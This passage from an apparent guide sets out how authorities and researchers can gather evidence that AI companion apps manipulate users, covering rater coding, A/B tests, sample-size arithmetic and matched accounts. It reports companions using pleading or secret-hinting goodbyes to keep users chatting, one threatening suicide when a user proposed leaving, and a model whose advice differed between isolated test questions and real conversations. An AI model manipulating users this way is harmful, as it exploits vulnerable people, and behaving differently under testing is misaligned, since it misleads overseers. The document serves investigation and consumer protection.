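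4. Remove the app's name from the replies, shuffle them and give them to at least two trained raters. Drop any category on which the raters cannot agree, as Maier and colleagues did with five of theirs. An AI model can rate the remaining replies if people check a sample.
5. Recruit adults and randomly assign them to a chatbot with the tactic or without it. Outsiders have to build a copy for this because they cannot change the real app.

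Investigators can ask real users for their chats to see what a chatbot says to someone after months of intimacy, which test accounts miss. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. One companion had threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Volunteers are not typical users, so their chats show what can happen but not how often. In the EU, people can request their conversations from the company under the GDPR and give them to investigators.

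### Evidence that only the company has

The remaining steps depend on the company's records, and usually on legal powers to obtain them:

6. Obtain the system's instructions and training objectives, and find out who approved them.
7. Use the logs to count how many real users met each tactic and what they did next.
8. Request all A/B tests, in which the company showed randomly chosen users different versions, including tests of versions it abandoned.
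9. Look for harm among the same users over time, for example in spending, use at night, complaints and messages about self-harm. Ask a clinician to assess serious cases.

Suppose an invented companion app called Milo has run such a test. Half its users got a plain goodbye, and 25% of them stayed. The other half got a hint about a secret, and 30% stayed. "Staying" means sending at least one more message that isn't another goodbye. To tell these rates apart reliably, the test needs about this many users in each group:

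(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 stands for 5% significance, so if the hint did nothing, the test would still show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 stands for 80% power, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The middle bracket reflects how much users vary, and the last one is the gap squared, so small gaps need very large groups. Telling 30% from 20% takes about 290 users per group, which a university could recruit, but telling 30% from 29% takes about 32,600.

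With 1,250 users in each group, the authority could say with 95% confidence that the hint raised the stay rate by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Each user should count only once, because someone who says goodbye every night would otherwise contribute hundreds of similar observations and make the result look more certain than it is.

Of every 30 people who stayed after the hint, 25 would probably have stayed anyway. The result would therefore support a case under the Commission's test, if five percentage points count as appreciable, but not under a literal reading of the Danish test. It would not show whether the hint caused harm, which is rarer and so harder to detect. If the hint doubled the risk of a serious crisis from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 users, the experiment would need about 23,500 users in each group to detect the increase.

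If the company never ran an A/B test, the authority could ask it to switch the tactic off for a random half of its users. This would not expose anyone to more manipulation than before. The authority's powers mainly concern existing documents and data, so it might need the company's consent for the test. A company confident in its product would have a reason to agree.

### Obstacles and how to deal with them

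A personalised chatbot may treat every user differently, so the company can dismiss any test conversation as untypical. Researchers can address this objection by using matched accounts. If 100 accounts mention a recent break-up, 100 otherwise identical accounts do not, and only the first group gets pleading goodbyes, the difference is evidence of targeting. The logs can then show whether real users had the same experience. De Freitas and colleagues found some tactics after only four exchanges, so those tactics need no personalisation.

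Companies also update their models, sometimes in the middle of an investigation. Saved and dated conversations still prove what the app did before. If an update removes the app's pleading goodbyes and conversations become shorter, that suggests the goodbyes had been keeping users talking, though the update may have changed other things too.

A system that behaves differently when someone tests it is harder to deal with. The donation experiment gives a mild example. When the researchers asked the model the question in isolation, it gave the whole GBP 97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations with real people, it suggested an average of about GBP 37. The model was probably adapting to its users, not hiding anything, but a test with isolated questions would have given a false picture of its advice.

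Simulated users can also produce misleading results. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in artificial dialogues than in those with real participants. This calls for caution about the 1,200 goodbyes, where GPT-4o played the user, and about *CogManip* (2026), which tests 13 models with one AI model as the user and another as the judge. Investigators should make their test accounts behave like ordinary customers and compare the results with the company's logs or volunteers' chats to find manipulation that occurs only with real users.

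Researchers are least free to test manipulation on the people who most need the bans' protection. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, used imaginary problems and explained the deception afterwards. These precautions mean their results may understate the danger to vulnerable users. Even among the healthy participants, those with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase.

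An authority can largely avoid this dilemma because it investigates products already on sale. It can pose as a 14-year-old without involving a child, and use the logs to study what has already happened to vulnerable users. Under the vulnerability ban, it also needs less experimental proof when the users are children. If the records show that people are in danger now, the authority should have the tactic switched off for everyone, even though it would lose its comparison group.
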